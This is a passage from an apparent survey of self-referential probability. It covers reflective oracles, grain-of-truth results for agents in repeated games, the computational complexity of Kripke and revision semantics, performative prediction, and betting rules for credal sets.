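Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query yes with probability 1/2 and no with probability 1/2. If C used a threshold of 0.8 instead, then by the same argument it would output 1 with probability 0.8, and O would answer yes with probability 0.2. A program that follows the answer instead of doing the opposite behaves like the yoga student. It can consistently output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and the definition does not determine which.

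The cases are the same as in the argument about π, which ruled out every probability, but the result differs at exactly 1/2. If P(π) is 1/2, π is false, because π is the claim that its probability is below 1/2. C's output at 1/2 depends on a random answer, so a reasoner who gives probability 1/2 to C outputting 1 is exactly right. A reasoner who follows Christiano's principle, however, gives credence 1/2 to π even though π is false at that credence.

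No program with access to O can do what π describes, which is to output 1 exactly when its own probability of outputting 1 is below 1/2. That would require an exact comparison, which O does not provide. C is the closest a program can get. The oracle therefore gives no verdict on π itself.

#### Alice with an oracle

Suppose Alice and her boss are both programs with access to O. Alice estimates her chance of promotion with ten queries and writes down the midpoint of the last interval. The boss reads the number and promotes her if it is below 1/2.

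Alice's first query is whether her chance exceeds 1/2. If her true chance is 1/2 and the answer is yes, the later answers bring her estimate down towards 1/2, and she writes about 0.5005. If the answer is no, she writes about 0.4995. She gets the promotion exactly when the first answer is no, so she is in the same position as C, and her chance must be 1/2. Both numbers are within 0.0005 of her true chance.

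However, anyone who sees 0.4995 on Alice's desk, including Alice, can tell that she will be promoted. The question "Will I be promoted, given that I wrote 0.4995?" is about a different program, which takes her note as input, and O will answer yes to it. If the boss waited for her revised credence and responded to that, there would be yet another program to ask about. The oracle gives Alice accurate knowledge of her chances before the random answers come in. As with a logical inductor, a designer still has to decide when she may look at her own results.

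### A predictor among its own hypotheses

A Bayesian player of a repeated game starts with a list of strategies the other players might be using, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if such players respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, which means, roughly, that the player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

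This requirement is demanding because the other players are also Bayesian and have their own beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where it holds. The example uses the strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best response is also a strategy of this kind. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best response may no longer be in the set. We could add it, but as Meulemans and colleagues explain, this changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, which we then have to add too. We need a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about itself, which is again a kind of fixed point.

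The class of all computable strategies is too small for agents that predict one another, because a predictor that considers all of them is not itself computable. The same problem recurs if we give the programs a stronger deterministic oracle. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an optimal predictor for the enlarged class needs more than that oracle can supply.

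A reflective oracle O closes this gap if the hypotheses are all the programs that can consult it. Each program can estimate any other's predictions by querying O repeatedly. With some care over programs that may not halt, another such program can output a weighted average of all their predictions, so the ideal predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

The player's choice of action can be on the list too. Suppose the player expects a reward of 0.8 from action 0 and 0.6 from action 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4 and asks O whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is no, so the player takes action 0. The player uses O because comparing estimates of the two rewards directly might never end if they are equal, since no finite precision is enough to show equality. When the rewards are equal, the program outputs 1 with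 probability 1/2 and O picks an action at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

In matching pennies, the players' choices are consistent only if both players are indifferent between heads and tails. If O made the first player choose heads with probability above 1/2, the second player would strictly prefer tails. The first player would then prefer tails too, contradicting the assumption. Both must therefore choose heads with probability exactly 1/2, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any one-shot game of this kind, players who use a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle.

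### Playing a game without knowing what it is

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends these results to long games. If the players know which repeated game they are playing and share a reflective oracle, the list of programs with access to O satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Earlier work by Leike and colleagues claimed this but did not fully prove it.

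Several theorems had suggested that no rich list of strategies could work. John Nachbar proved that, for many repeated games, four natural conditions on such a list cannot all hold. One condition is, roughly, that for every randomising strategy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one has a fair chance of making. The list of oracle programs fails this condition because it contains a relative of C. With all the programs numbered, this strategy uses O in round t to find which move program t is more likely to make, then makes the other one. If program t is deterministic, it always departs from this strategy in round t, so no deterministic program can imitate the strategy in every round.

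Players whose priors contain a grain of truth can still fail to learn better strategies if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could do better by changing strategy, but both have dogmatic priors under which any change would very probably end all future reward. They therefore never try anything else and never find out that this is false.

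Thompson sampling solves this problem by making players experiment. Each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts optimally for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that if all players do this, the probability that each is within any given margin of a best response converges to 1. This holds in every computable multi-player game, even if the players don't initially know that other players exist. However, they may respond badly in situations that never come up, because they don't learn about them.

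The strategies are also limit computable, because there is a limit computable reflective oracle. A program can search for one by building tables of approximate answers to the first query, the first two, the first three and so on. It can check in finite time whether a table is consistent so far. If a table has no consistent extension, the program changes earlier entries. Each entry converges to a final value after finitely many major revisions, but the program can never determine whether another revision is coming.

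One weakness of these results is that all the players have to use the same oracle. The paper concedes that this is hard to justify for separate players, but speculates that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that models both itself and its surroundings, because no other agent has to share the oracle.

### Agents that predict their own acts

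Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that use causal decision theory. To evaluate an action, such an agent works out what would happen if its output were replaced by that action while everything else ran as before. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe agents that form hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and generates both its actions and its observations. The agent's choice of action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in.

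The two approaches differ when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal agent holds its copy's move fixed, so it defects, because defecting pays 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. An agent that treats its own action as evidence considers how likely its copy is to make the same move. If that probability is s whichever move the agent makes, cooperating pays 3s on average and defecting pays s + 5(1 − s). Cooperation is better if s is above 5/7, and if the agent is certain that the moves match, cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 1.

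Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have principled grounds for such beliefs. The agents' prior favours universes with short descriptions, and it takes fewer bits to describe a universe that runs one program twice than one that runs two unrelated programs. They prove that under this prior an agent's actions always carry some information about its environment. They also prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions are correlated with everyone else's.

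The agents cooperate because of how they evaluate actions, and the oracle is compatible with either way of evaluating them. The consistency of the predictions will not persuade someone who thinks it irrational to treat one's own choice as evidence about a causally separate copy.

The oracle does affect whether an agent can learn while predicting itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together without an oracle. Its actions come from a process more complex than any of its hypotheses, so its own history may fit none of them. In an environment that returns each action as the next reward, the agent's probability for the correct rewards shrinks to zero for some sequences of actions. Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent might never choose such a sequence, so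 this does not prove that it would fail in practice. A reflective oracle removes the difficulty because the agent's actions then come from a program among its own hypotheses. The paper calls this approach "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", but considers the agent's unbounded computing power a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

### Forecasts when only part of the world is predictable

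The results so far assume that some hypothesis on the list describes the whole environment correctly. Often a forecaster can find only partial rules. For example, every even-numbered bit in a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn a rule this simple. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits so that, infinitely often, it gives the correct even-numbered bit a probability well below 1.

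Kusum proves that the predictor with a reflective oracle learns all such rules. A rule consists of two computable functions that take the bits so far and return a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1. For the repetition rule, both bounds equal the previous bit at even positions, and at odd positions they are 0 and 1, which rules nothing out. Let dₜ be the distance between the predictor's forecast for bit t and the interval from l to u, with dₜ = 0 if the forecast is inside. If the source of the data obeys the bounds, then

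2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

Here E is the average over sequences from that source, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. Since the infinite sum has a finite average, the distance goes to 0 with probability 1. If K + C were 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 would be below 3,500, no matter how long the sequence is.

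The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. Each correction improves the rival's expected score. But the rival is a program with access to O, so it is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor's score can never fall more than K + C points behind. The corrections must therefore become small. This guarantee depends on the predictor's hypotheses being able to run the predictor, and Campbell-Moore's theorems provide nothing similar.

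The predictor is also calibrated. If its forecasts fall in some range often enough, the share of the bits it forecasts there that turn out to be 1 eventually lies in that range or arbitrarily close to it. Forecasts near the ends of the range count for less, so that the weights vary continuously. Kusum proves this for every sequence of bits, whatever its source.

That includes sequences designed to undermine the predictor. In one such sequence, each bit is 1 exactly when the forecast for it is below 1/2. If the forecast were below 0.49 infinitely often, all those bits would be 1, and the predictor would not be calibrated. The same argument applies to forecasts above 0.51 and to any other margin. Kusum's result therefore implies that the forecasts converge to 1/2 and that, in the long run, half the bits are 1. A logical inductor's prices for the sentences πₙ also converge to 1/2, but the share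 of true sentences is not guaranteed to. Kusum's setting is easier in one respect, because the predictor always receives each bit before it forecasts the next.

### Programs that never halt

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 1/3, outputs 0 with probability 1/3, and otherwise runs forever. The two conditions on O don't apply here because they cover only programs that are certain to halt. The full definition requires each program to have a cutoff q that is at least the probability of a 1 and at most 1 minus the probability of a 0. O answers yes for thresholds below q and no for thresholds above it. A program that is certain to halt has only one possible cutoff, but for this program q can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

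The strong Kleene construction would leave such a range as it is, whereas the oracle picks a number in it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. It is at least consistent, because a program that runs another program gets the same completion. But the oracle is still filling in an undetermined value, much as one might declare a self-supporting sentence true because nothing prevents it.

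If a program is certain to run forever, its cutoff can be any number from 0 to 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses this freedom to show that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable given some reflective oracle. An oracle's answers can therefore contain information unrelated to the behaviour of the programs it describes.

This may not matter much for forecasting. The predictor's list contains hypotheses whose predictions are partly invented, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that the predictor's forecasts still converge to the truth in any computable environment, with the usual bound on total error.

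In games, the oracle's arbitrary values help make the theory work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young observed that a rational player of matching pennies randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. If the payoffs change by small random amounts, the chance of exact equality is zero, so the players stop randomising and become predictable, and they can't predict each other while also responding rationally. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* replies that its games don't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's treatment of programs that don't halt can shift the players' expectations until the two moves are exactly equal. This rescues the theorem, but it is a strange account of how real players come to randomise, because their indifference may depend on invented facts about what endless computations would have produced.

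Meulemans and colleagues propose a second kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, that avoids the invention. Programs query it with a history, a possible next bit and a threshold to learn whether one particular predictor gives that bit a probability above the threshold. The predictor averages over all programs that can consult this same oracle, and programs that run forever without producing the next bit contribute nothing to its forecast. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, but all agents using it must share the same prior. A program may also make only a limited number of queries for each bit it outputs, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With ordinary reflective oracles, agents can have different priors and plan over an infinite future. The paper therefore offers the new oracle as an alternative and leaves combining the advantages of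 both to later work.

### An heir or a replacement

Each query to a reflective oracle is about a single program, so it can't directly express the generalisations that Campbell-Moore wanted. One could test a general claim by querying the oracle about a program that checks each case in turn and outputs 1 if it finds an exception. If the claim is false, the program halts and the oracle's answer is reliable. If it is true, the program runs forever and the oracle may give any answer, including one that wrongly indicates an exception. Leike and colleagues prove that no algorithm for deciding which programs halt works with every reflective oracle.

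The same restriction explains why the oracle can cover all programs at once, while in some of Campbell-Moore's models no stable set of probability functions covers every sentence. McGee's sentence γ rules out such a set in those models because it depends on infinitely many layers of certainty together. A program that halts makes only finitely many queries, so small enough changes in the oracle's answers change its output probabilities only slightly. The fixed-point theorem needs this kind of continuity, which quantified sentences like γ lack.

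The oracle's method derives from the type-free semantics. It replaces a hierarchy of levels with a fixed point, and it starts from the same upper and lower bounds as the strong Kleene construction. This history is a reconstruction, and the more direct source is Christiano's work on open intervals.

For an agent that has to predict acts, the oracle can replace the semantics. It gives the contrary program one probability, whereas the semantics gives π a range or a choice of values. It also lets the agent choose an action and update by conditionalization, which Campbell-Moore's axioms do not. The oracle can't replace the semantics for a reasoner who wants to state and prove general laws about her own credences. She could add a symbol for O to the language of arithmetic and describe the oracle's answers in it without paradox, since those answers are fixed facts. But if she also wanted a probability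 for every sentence of that language, including sentences about those probabilities, she would have to deal with π again.

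## How much computation the self-models need

Strong Kleene fixed points, revision sequences and reflective oracles are all non-computable, but some are much further from being computable than others. A program can produce guesses that eventually become correct for only some non-computable objects. If a designer needs only a finite list of credences, a program can often calculate them exactly, so the problem becomes how long the calculation takes.

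### Programs that can change their minds

A function is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* also uses the slightly weaker notion of an estimable function, whose value a program can compute to within any error chosen in advance, such as 0.001.

No program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. But a program can approach the answers by writing "no" next to every program, running them all a little at a time, and changing "no" to "yes" whenever one halts. Every entry is eventually correct, although we can't always tell whether a "no" is final. *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (Welch, 2014) describes a more general procedure, studied by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold, in which a machine can change each entry any finite number of times. Anything such a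 machine can produce is called limit computable.

At least one reflective oracle is limit computable. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable, and they converge over time, so its limit prices are also limit computable.

A reflective oracle can't be estimable. If it were, one could write a program that estimates which answer the oracle is more likely to give about that program and does the opposite. The program would always behave the same way, so the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty, but its more likely answer would be wrong.

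Neither classification guarantees a reasonable running time. Limit computability sets no deadline for the guesses to become correct. A logical inductor finishes each day's computation, but it has to find prices at which a combined trader can gain almost nothing. The simplest search tries every combination of prices. For ten sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations, and the required precision increases every day.

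### When guesses don't converge

Some questions are too hard even for a machine that can revise its answer before settling on one. An example is whether a given program halts on only finitely many inputs. A machine could write "yes" and switch briefly to "no" each time it finds another input on which the program halts. If there are finitely many such inputs, its answer settles on "yes"; otherwise it keeps switching forever. Counting an answer that never settles as "no" at stage ω gives the right result, but only after infinitely many steps.

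Arithmetic contains much harder questions, since its sentences can alternate between "for every number" and "there is a number" any number of times. The first stage of the strong Kleene construction settles all of these sentences. The first recomputation in a revision sequence gives every true one probability 1 and every false one probability 0. So even if a designer stops after one stage, no program's guesses converge to the result.

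This part of the difficulty affects any reasoner who is certain of every arithmetical truth, with or without self-reference. A logical inductor avoids it by remaining uncertain about some of those truths. Using Campbell-Moore's axioms without the ω-rule also avoids it, because a program can list everything that follows from those axioms.

#### What self-reference adds

Suppose a program describes an infinite tree by listing the children of any node, and a node may have infinitely many children. Does every path down from the root eventually end? We can't check the paths one by one, because there may be more of them than there are whole numbers. Logicians call questions of this difficulty Π¹₁. They can be stated in the form "Does every set of whole numbers have this property?", where arithmetic can express the property.

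Speranski (2017), in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*, reports John Burgess's proof that Kripke's least fixed point is Π¹₁-complete under the strong Kleene rules. This means that the fixed point is itself Π¹₁ and that a program with access to it could answer every Π¹₁ question. A simplified argument shows how to use the fixed point to answer the question about the tree.

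1. For each node n, use the diagonal lemma to form a sentence S(n) equivalent to "S(m) is true for every child m of n".
2. If n has no children, S(n) holds trivially and settles as true at the first stage.
3. If n has children, S(n) settles as true once the sentences for all its children have. If a node's children take 1, 2, 3 and more stages without limit, its own sentence settles only after all the finite stages.
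4. If a path never ends, each sentence along it can settle only after the next one has. None of them ever does.

The sentence for the root therefore settles as true exactly when every path ends. Speranski shows that the whole construction needs so many stages that no program can describe their order.

The argument also works for probability if we replace "S(m) is true" with "S(m) has probability 1". In the coin model, for example, both worlds agree about arithmetic, so each S(n) settles in both worlds at the same stage or in neither. Campbell-Moore proves more generally that, in models whose worlds agree on all ordinary facts, a sentence has probability 1 if Kripke's construction makes it true, 0 if it makes it false, and the range [0, 1] otherwise. She also gives a translation that replaces claims about probability with claims about truth. A program can carry out this translation, so for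 the language of arithmetic the probability version in these models is also Π¹₁-complete. This conclusion is an inference from her theorems and Burgess's result.

Choosing another fixed point may not help. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) shows that every fixed point of a related construction is Π¹₁-hard relative to the facts and settings that define it, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem at that level. Changing the logic doesn't reliably help either. Several supervaluational versions of Kripke's construction have least fixed points at the same level, and even their early stages are Π¹₁-hard. Under the "weak Kleene" rules, which leave a compound sentence unsettled whenever any part is, the difficulty can depend on how one assigns code numbers to sentences.

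#### Revision sequences

Hans Herzberger's revision theory of truth is harder still to compute. At a limit stage, his rule counts a sentence as true only if it was true at every stage from some point onwards. Welch's *On Semantical Approaches to Truth I* shows that the sentences that eventually stay true encode the same information as a list of which infinite-time Turing machines settle on an output. These are imaginary machines that keep computing after infinitely many steps. Hamkins and Lewis's *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (1998) shows that such machines can decide every Π¹₁ question.

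Gupta and the logician Nuel Belnap considered sentences that become stably true from every starting point, with complete freedom at limit stages. Welch places these at level Π¹₂, and a variant called categorical truth at Π¹₃. Each level adds another alternation between "for every set of numbers" and "there is a set of numbers". Kremer reports that Burgess's survey *The Truth Is Never Simple* (1986) found levels from Π¹₁ to Π¹₂, or their counterparts, depending on the definition of truth.

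The tree sentences also give a lower bound on the complexity of Campbell-Moore's revision sequences over worlds. If every probability starts at 0, the root's sentence eventually becomes true and stays true exactly when every path ends. Deciding which sentences eventually stay true is therefore at least as hard as the questions at Kripke's level. This is again an inference. Herzberger's higher level doesn't necessarily apply to these sequences, because his limit rule differs from Campbell-Moore's. Welch attributes the complexity of revision to the limit rule, and finds the same level even when the rule for ordinary stages is much simpler or more complicated.

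The table ranks the methods from easiest to hardest.

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Computable | A logical inductor's price on a given day |
| Limit computable | A logical inductor's limit prices; at least one reflective oracle |
| All arithmetical truths | The first strong Kleene stage in a purely arithmetical model |
| Π¹₁ | The least strong Kleene fixed point |
| Infinite-time machines | Herzberger's stable truths |
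| Π¹₂ | Truths stable from every starting point, with free choice at limits |
| Π¹₃ | Categorical truth |

### Small self-models

These results concern languages that contain all of arithmetic. A machine that only has to predict a few facts and a few of its own credences needs much less computation.

Suppose there are finitely many worlds and a finite list of sentences without quantifiers such as "for every number", and the list includes every sentence its members mention. Suppose also that a program can look up the ordinary facts and the weights of the worlds. The program can then complete the strong Kleene construction exactly. Each stage settles at least one new sentence at some world or changes nothing, and the construction is finished once a stage changes nothing. A settled verdict never changes, so the number of stages that settle anything is at most the number of sentences times the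 number of worlds.

Consider a forecaster who gives weight 0.7 to a world where it rains and 0.3 to one where it stays dry, whichever of them is actual. The list contains five sentences:

- R: it rains
- A: the probability of R is at least 0.6
- B: it rains, or the probability of A is at least 0.9
- D: the probability of B is at least 0.8
- π: the probability of π is not at least 1/2.

| Stage | What settles |
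|---|---|
| 1 | R is true in the rainy world and false in the dry one; B is true in the rainy world |
| 2 | A is true in both worlds |
| 3 | B is true in the dry world |
| 4 | D is true in both worlds |
| 5 | nothing |

D isn't settled until stage 4 because B is true only in the rainy world until stage 3, and that world's weight of 0.7 isn't enough. The bound allows up to ten stages that settle something, but four are enough here. The program can also detect that π will never settle, because the fifth stage changed nothing.

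With 1,000 sentences and 100 worlds, at most 100,000 stages can settle anything, which an ordinary computer can handle. The number of worlds is a more serious problem. A machine that is uncertain about 50 independent yes-or-no facts needs more than 10¹⁵ worlds to represent every combination. Any method that lists all the possibilities has this problem, including methods that ignore self-reference.

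Revision over worlds is also computable for such a list, since the values must eventually repeat. But a value can change back, so the argument that a small number of stages is enough doesn't apply.

### Solving for one credence

The strong Kleene construction takes little computation in these cases partly because it can leave π with a range. Getting a single number requires finding a fixed point, which π does not have, although a smoother version of Alice's problem does.

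Suppose the boss's decision is partly random, and Alice's chance of promotion falls steadily as her credence p rises:

chance of promotion = 1/2 − L(p − 1/2)

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, we use 0 or 1 instead. L measures how strongly the boss reacts. The fixed point is always 1/2, and the reaction becomes more like the original sharp threshold as L increases.

Alice could look for the fixed point by repeatedly adopting the chance that her last credence produced. If she starts at 0.3, she gets these values:

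| Round | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.300 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.700 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.300 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.700 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.000 |

Each round moves her to the other side of 1/2 and multiplies her distance from it by L, until she reaches 0 or 1. She therefore converges to 1/2 if L is below 1. If L is 1, she alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If L is above 1, she ends up alternating between 0 and 1, unless she starts at exactly 1/2.

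Bisection works for every L. Alice picks the middle of the interval from 0 to 1 and checks whether the resulting chance would be higher or lower than that credence. If it would be higher, there is a fixed point in the upper half, and if lower, in the lower half. In this example, the midpoint is itself a fixed point, so she finds it on the first try. A larger L requires more precision, but not many more halvings. Even if L is a million, 27 halvings are enough to find a credence within 0.01 of the chance it produces.

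Bisection works for any continuous reaction of this kind, but not for the original boss. In the boss's case it would converge to 1/2, where the chance jumps from 1 to 0, but 1/2 would still be wrong.

### Solving for many credences at once

A machine may have many credences that affect one another's accuracy. Machine learning researchers study a similar problem as performative prediction, in which announcing a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more because its model predicts a default. The higher cost can then cause the default. By contrast, a hospital's prediction that a patient will be readmitted may lead to extra care that prevents the readmission.

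A model is performatively stable if it makes the best predictions for the data that result from using it. The obvious way to find one is to use a model, retrain it on the resulting data, and repeat. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to find an approximately stable model by any method. The results depend on a number ρ, which limits how much the retrained model can change relative to a change in the model in use. In the smoothed version of Alice's problem, ρ is L.

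Retraining converges if ρ is below 1, because each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ρ. It can still be slow when ρ is close to 1. If each round multiplies the distance by exactly ρ, making it 1,000 times smaller takes 10 rounds when ρ is 0.5 but almost 700 when ρ is 0.99.

When ρ is just above 1, the problem becomes PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast method, meaning one whose running time is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium is in this class, and a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for all the others. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if the permitted error is 0.001 on their scale, the problem is already this hard for values of ρ up to about 1.07, even if the model minimises squared error and the data respond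 linearly.

They show that hard cases can occur so close to 1 by disguising one problem as another. Take any hard problem of finding a fixed point of a function T, and let the data respond to a model x by moving only slightly towards T(x):

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

Here λ is a small positive number. The functions g and T have the same fixed points, but g moves x only slightly, so ρ is only slightly above 1. Finding a stable model precisely enough would therefore solve the original problem. The smaller λ is, the more precise the answer must be, which explains why the problem can become easy again when ρ is very close to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast method for that case, which works only if ρ − 1 is tiny compared with the permitted error.

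We can apply the result to self-models by treating x as a list of credences and g(x) as the chances they produce, cutting off values below 0 or above 1 as before. This gives a version of Alice's problem with many promotions, where her credence in one can affect her chance of another. Finding credences that approximately match the chances they produce is PPAD-complete in general. This application is our inference, but it uses the same squared-error setting as the theorem.

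Bisection doesn't work with more than one credence because a reaction no longer rules out half the possibilities. With one credence, whether the resulting chance is above or below it shows which side has a fixed point. With two, the reaction gives a direction in a square, but the fixed point doesn't have to lie in that direction. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if a method can learn only by trying models and seeing how retraining would change them, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds even for a fixed permitted error and requires no assumption about PPAD. If the permitted error is exponentially small, two parameters are enough for PPAD-hardness.

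These are worst cases, and real problems may have structure that makes them easier. For example, we don't yet know how hard it is to find stable models for the standard version of strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. Designers can also push ρ below 1 by penalising large parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful solutions.

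#### Accurate forecasts that are not stable

Juan Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can efficiently make accurate forecasts of social events no matter how the forecasts influence them. Accuracy there means that the forecasts match the outcomes on average across a set of tests. This is compatible with the results above, because a forecast can be accurate in that sense and still change when one recomputes it from its own effects.

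Suppose 1,000 people have bosses like Alice's, with the original sharp threshold. For each person, a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce a 49% or a 51% chance of promotion, and the person believes the forecast. Everyone who hears 49% gets promoted, and nobody who hears 51% does. About half are promoted, so the forecasts are accurate on average. They also pass any test that treats 49% and 51% almost alike. A test that separated the two groups would show that both forecasts were badly wrong.

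The forecaster is accurate on average even though no stable forecast exists for any of these people. A method that quickly achieves average accuracy therefore may not find a fixed point quickly, so Perdomo's result is compatible with the PPAD-completeness theorem.

Approximation removes the difficulty if a designer can accept average accuracy, or needs only ranges for a short list of sentences and a manageable number of worlds. But when the designer wants a single stable value for each of many interdependent credences, approximation replaces an uncomputable problem with one that may take too long to solve. In small cases, the strong Kleene construction can therefore take less computation than a method that requires single numbers, because it doesn't have to find a value for every sentence.

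## Betting, acting and learning when no probability is determined

A machine can save computation by leaving π with the range [0, 1], but it may still have to make decisions that depend on whether π is true. Suppose someone offers it a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if π is true. A reasoner with a single probability p for π expects to gain p − 0.4, so it buys the ticket if p is above 0.4. For a reasoner with the range [0, 1], the expected gain could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6.

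Ranges of probability are also used outside self-reference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists statistics, behavioural economics and the psychology of reasoning among the fields that use them. Theorists have therefore proposed general rules for acting on a credal set, and we can apply these rules to the ticket.

### Decision rules for credal sets

One rule ranks each act by its lowest possible expected value. Buying the ticket at 0.4 could have an expected value as low as −0.4, while refusing it has a value of 0, so the reasoner refuses. She also refuses to sell the ticket at 0.4, because she would have to pay out 1 if π were true, and her expected value could be as low as −0.6. She likewise refuses both to buy and to sell at every other price between 0 and 1.

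This rule also settles Alice's choice about the job elsewhere. Suppose the promotion is worth 10 to her, staying without it is worth 0, and the other job is worth 4. The worst expected result of staying is 0, so she takes the other job. But she would take it even if it were worth only 0.01. Her caution comes entirely from the rule, not from anything she knows about her boss.

A more permissive rule allows any act that some member of the credal set favours. A probability of 0.9 favours buying the ticket and a probability of 0.1 favours refusing it, so the reasoner may do either. But if she buys the ticket at 0.6 and later sells it back at 0.4, both of which the rule allows, she loses 0.2 whether or not π is true. She can avoid this by choosing between whole plans in advance, since no probability for π favours a plan that is certain to lose 0.2.

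The choice of semantics matters when she can buy several tickets. Suppose a ticket on π and a ticket on "not π" cost 0.4 each. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so buying both guarantees a gain of 0.2. The pair is worth 1 under every member of the supervaluational set {0, 1}, so she should buy both even under the worst-case rule. A reasoner who has only the two strong Kleene ranges and adds up their lowest values concludes that the pair could be worth nothing and refuses the guaranteed gain. A set of probability functions is therefore more useful for betting than a separate range for each sentence.

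### When the outcome depends on the bettor

These rules treat π like a coin with an unknown bias. But whether π is true depends on the bettor's own credence, which makes a difference even if she has a single credence and always bets according to it:

| Credence in π | Buys the ticket at 0.4? | π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | true | misses a gain of 0.6 |
| 0.45 | yes | true | gains 0.6 |
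| 0.7 | yes | false | loses 0.4 |

Campbell-Moore shows that someone who knows the bettor's credence can always exploit her if she is willing to buy and sell at a price equal to her credence. If her credence is 0.7, she pays 0.7 for a ticket that pays nothing. If it is 0.3, she sells a ticket for 0.3 and has to pay out 1. Whatever her credence, she loses at least 1/2 on the worse side of the bet. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. According to the usual Dutch book argument, a rational person avoids such bets by obeying the probability axioms, but obeying them doesn't protect the bettor here.

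A reasoner with a range of probabilities has a different problem, which is that the two sides must agree on how to settle the ticket. Under Campbell-Moore's closed-off semantics, π is true, so the ticket pays. Emmy can prove π from the axioms, but under the worst-case rule she must refuse the ticket because π's range is [0, 1]. If she trusts her proof and offers 0.9 for the ticket, someone who infers credences from betting prices would conclude that her credence is at least 0.9. If the ticket is settled by that inferred credence, π is false and she loses the bet.

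Alice's bets could affect her promotion in the same way. If her boss sees her pay 0.6 for a ticket on her promotion, he learns that she is confident and doesn't promote her. If he sees her pay 0.4, he can't tell which side of 1/2 her credence is on. If she follows the worst-case rule, she refuses every ticket, and he may take this as a lack of confidence and promote her. A decision rule can therefore affect the outcome of the bets it is used to evaluate.

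### Judging a credence by the world it would bring about

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a reasoner should take this influence into account when deciding what to believe. His argument concerns accuracy, which one can measure by squared error. The error of a credence c in a sentence is (1 − c)² if the sentence is true and c² if it is false. The total error is the sum over all sentences under consideration.

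The usual accuracy argument for the probability axioms, which goes back to James M. Joyce's 1998 work, compares credences while holding the facts fixed. Suppose a reasoner has credence 1/2 in π and credence 1 in "not π". These add up to more than 1, and moving to 0.25 and 0.75 would lower her total squared error whether π is true (from 1.25 to 1.125) or false (from 0.25 to 0.125).

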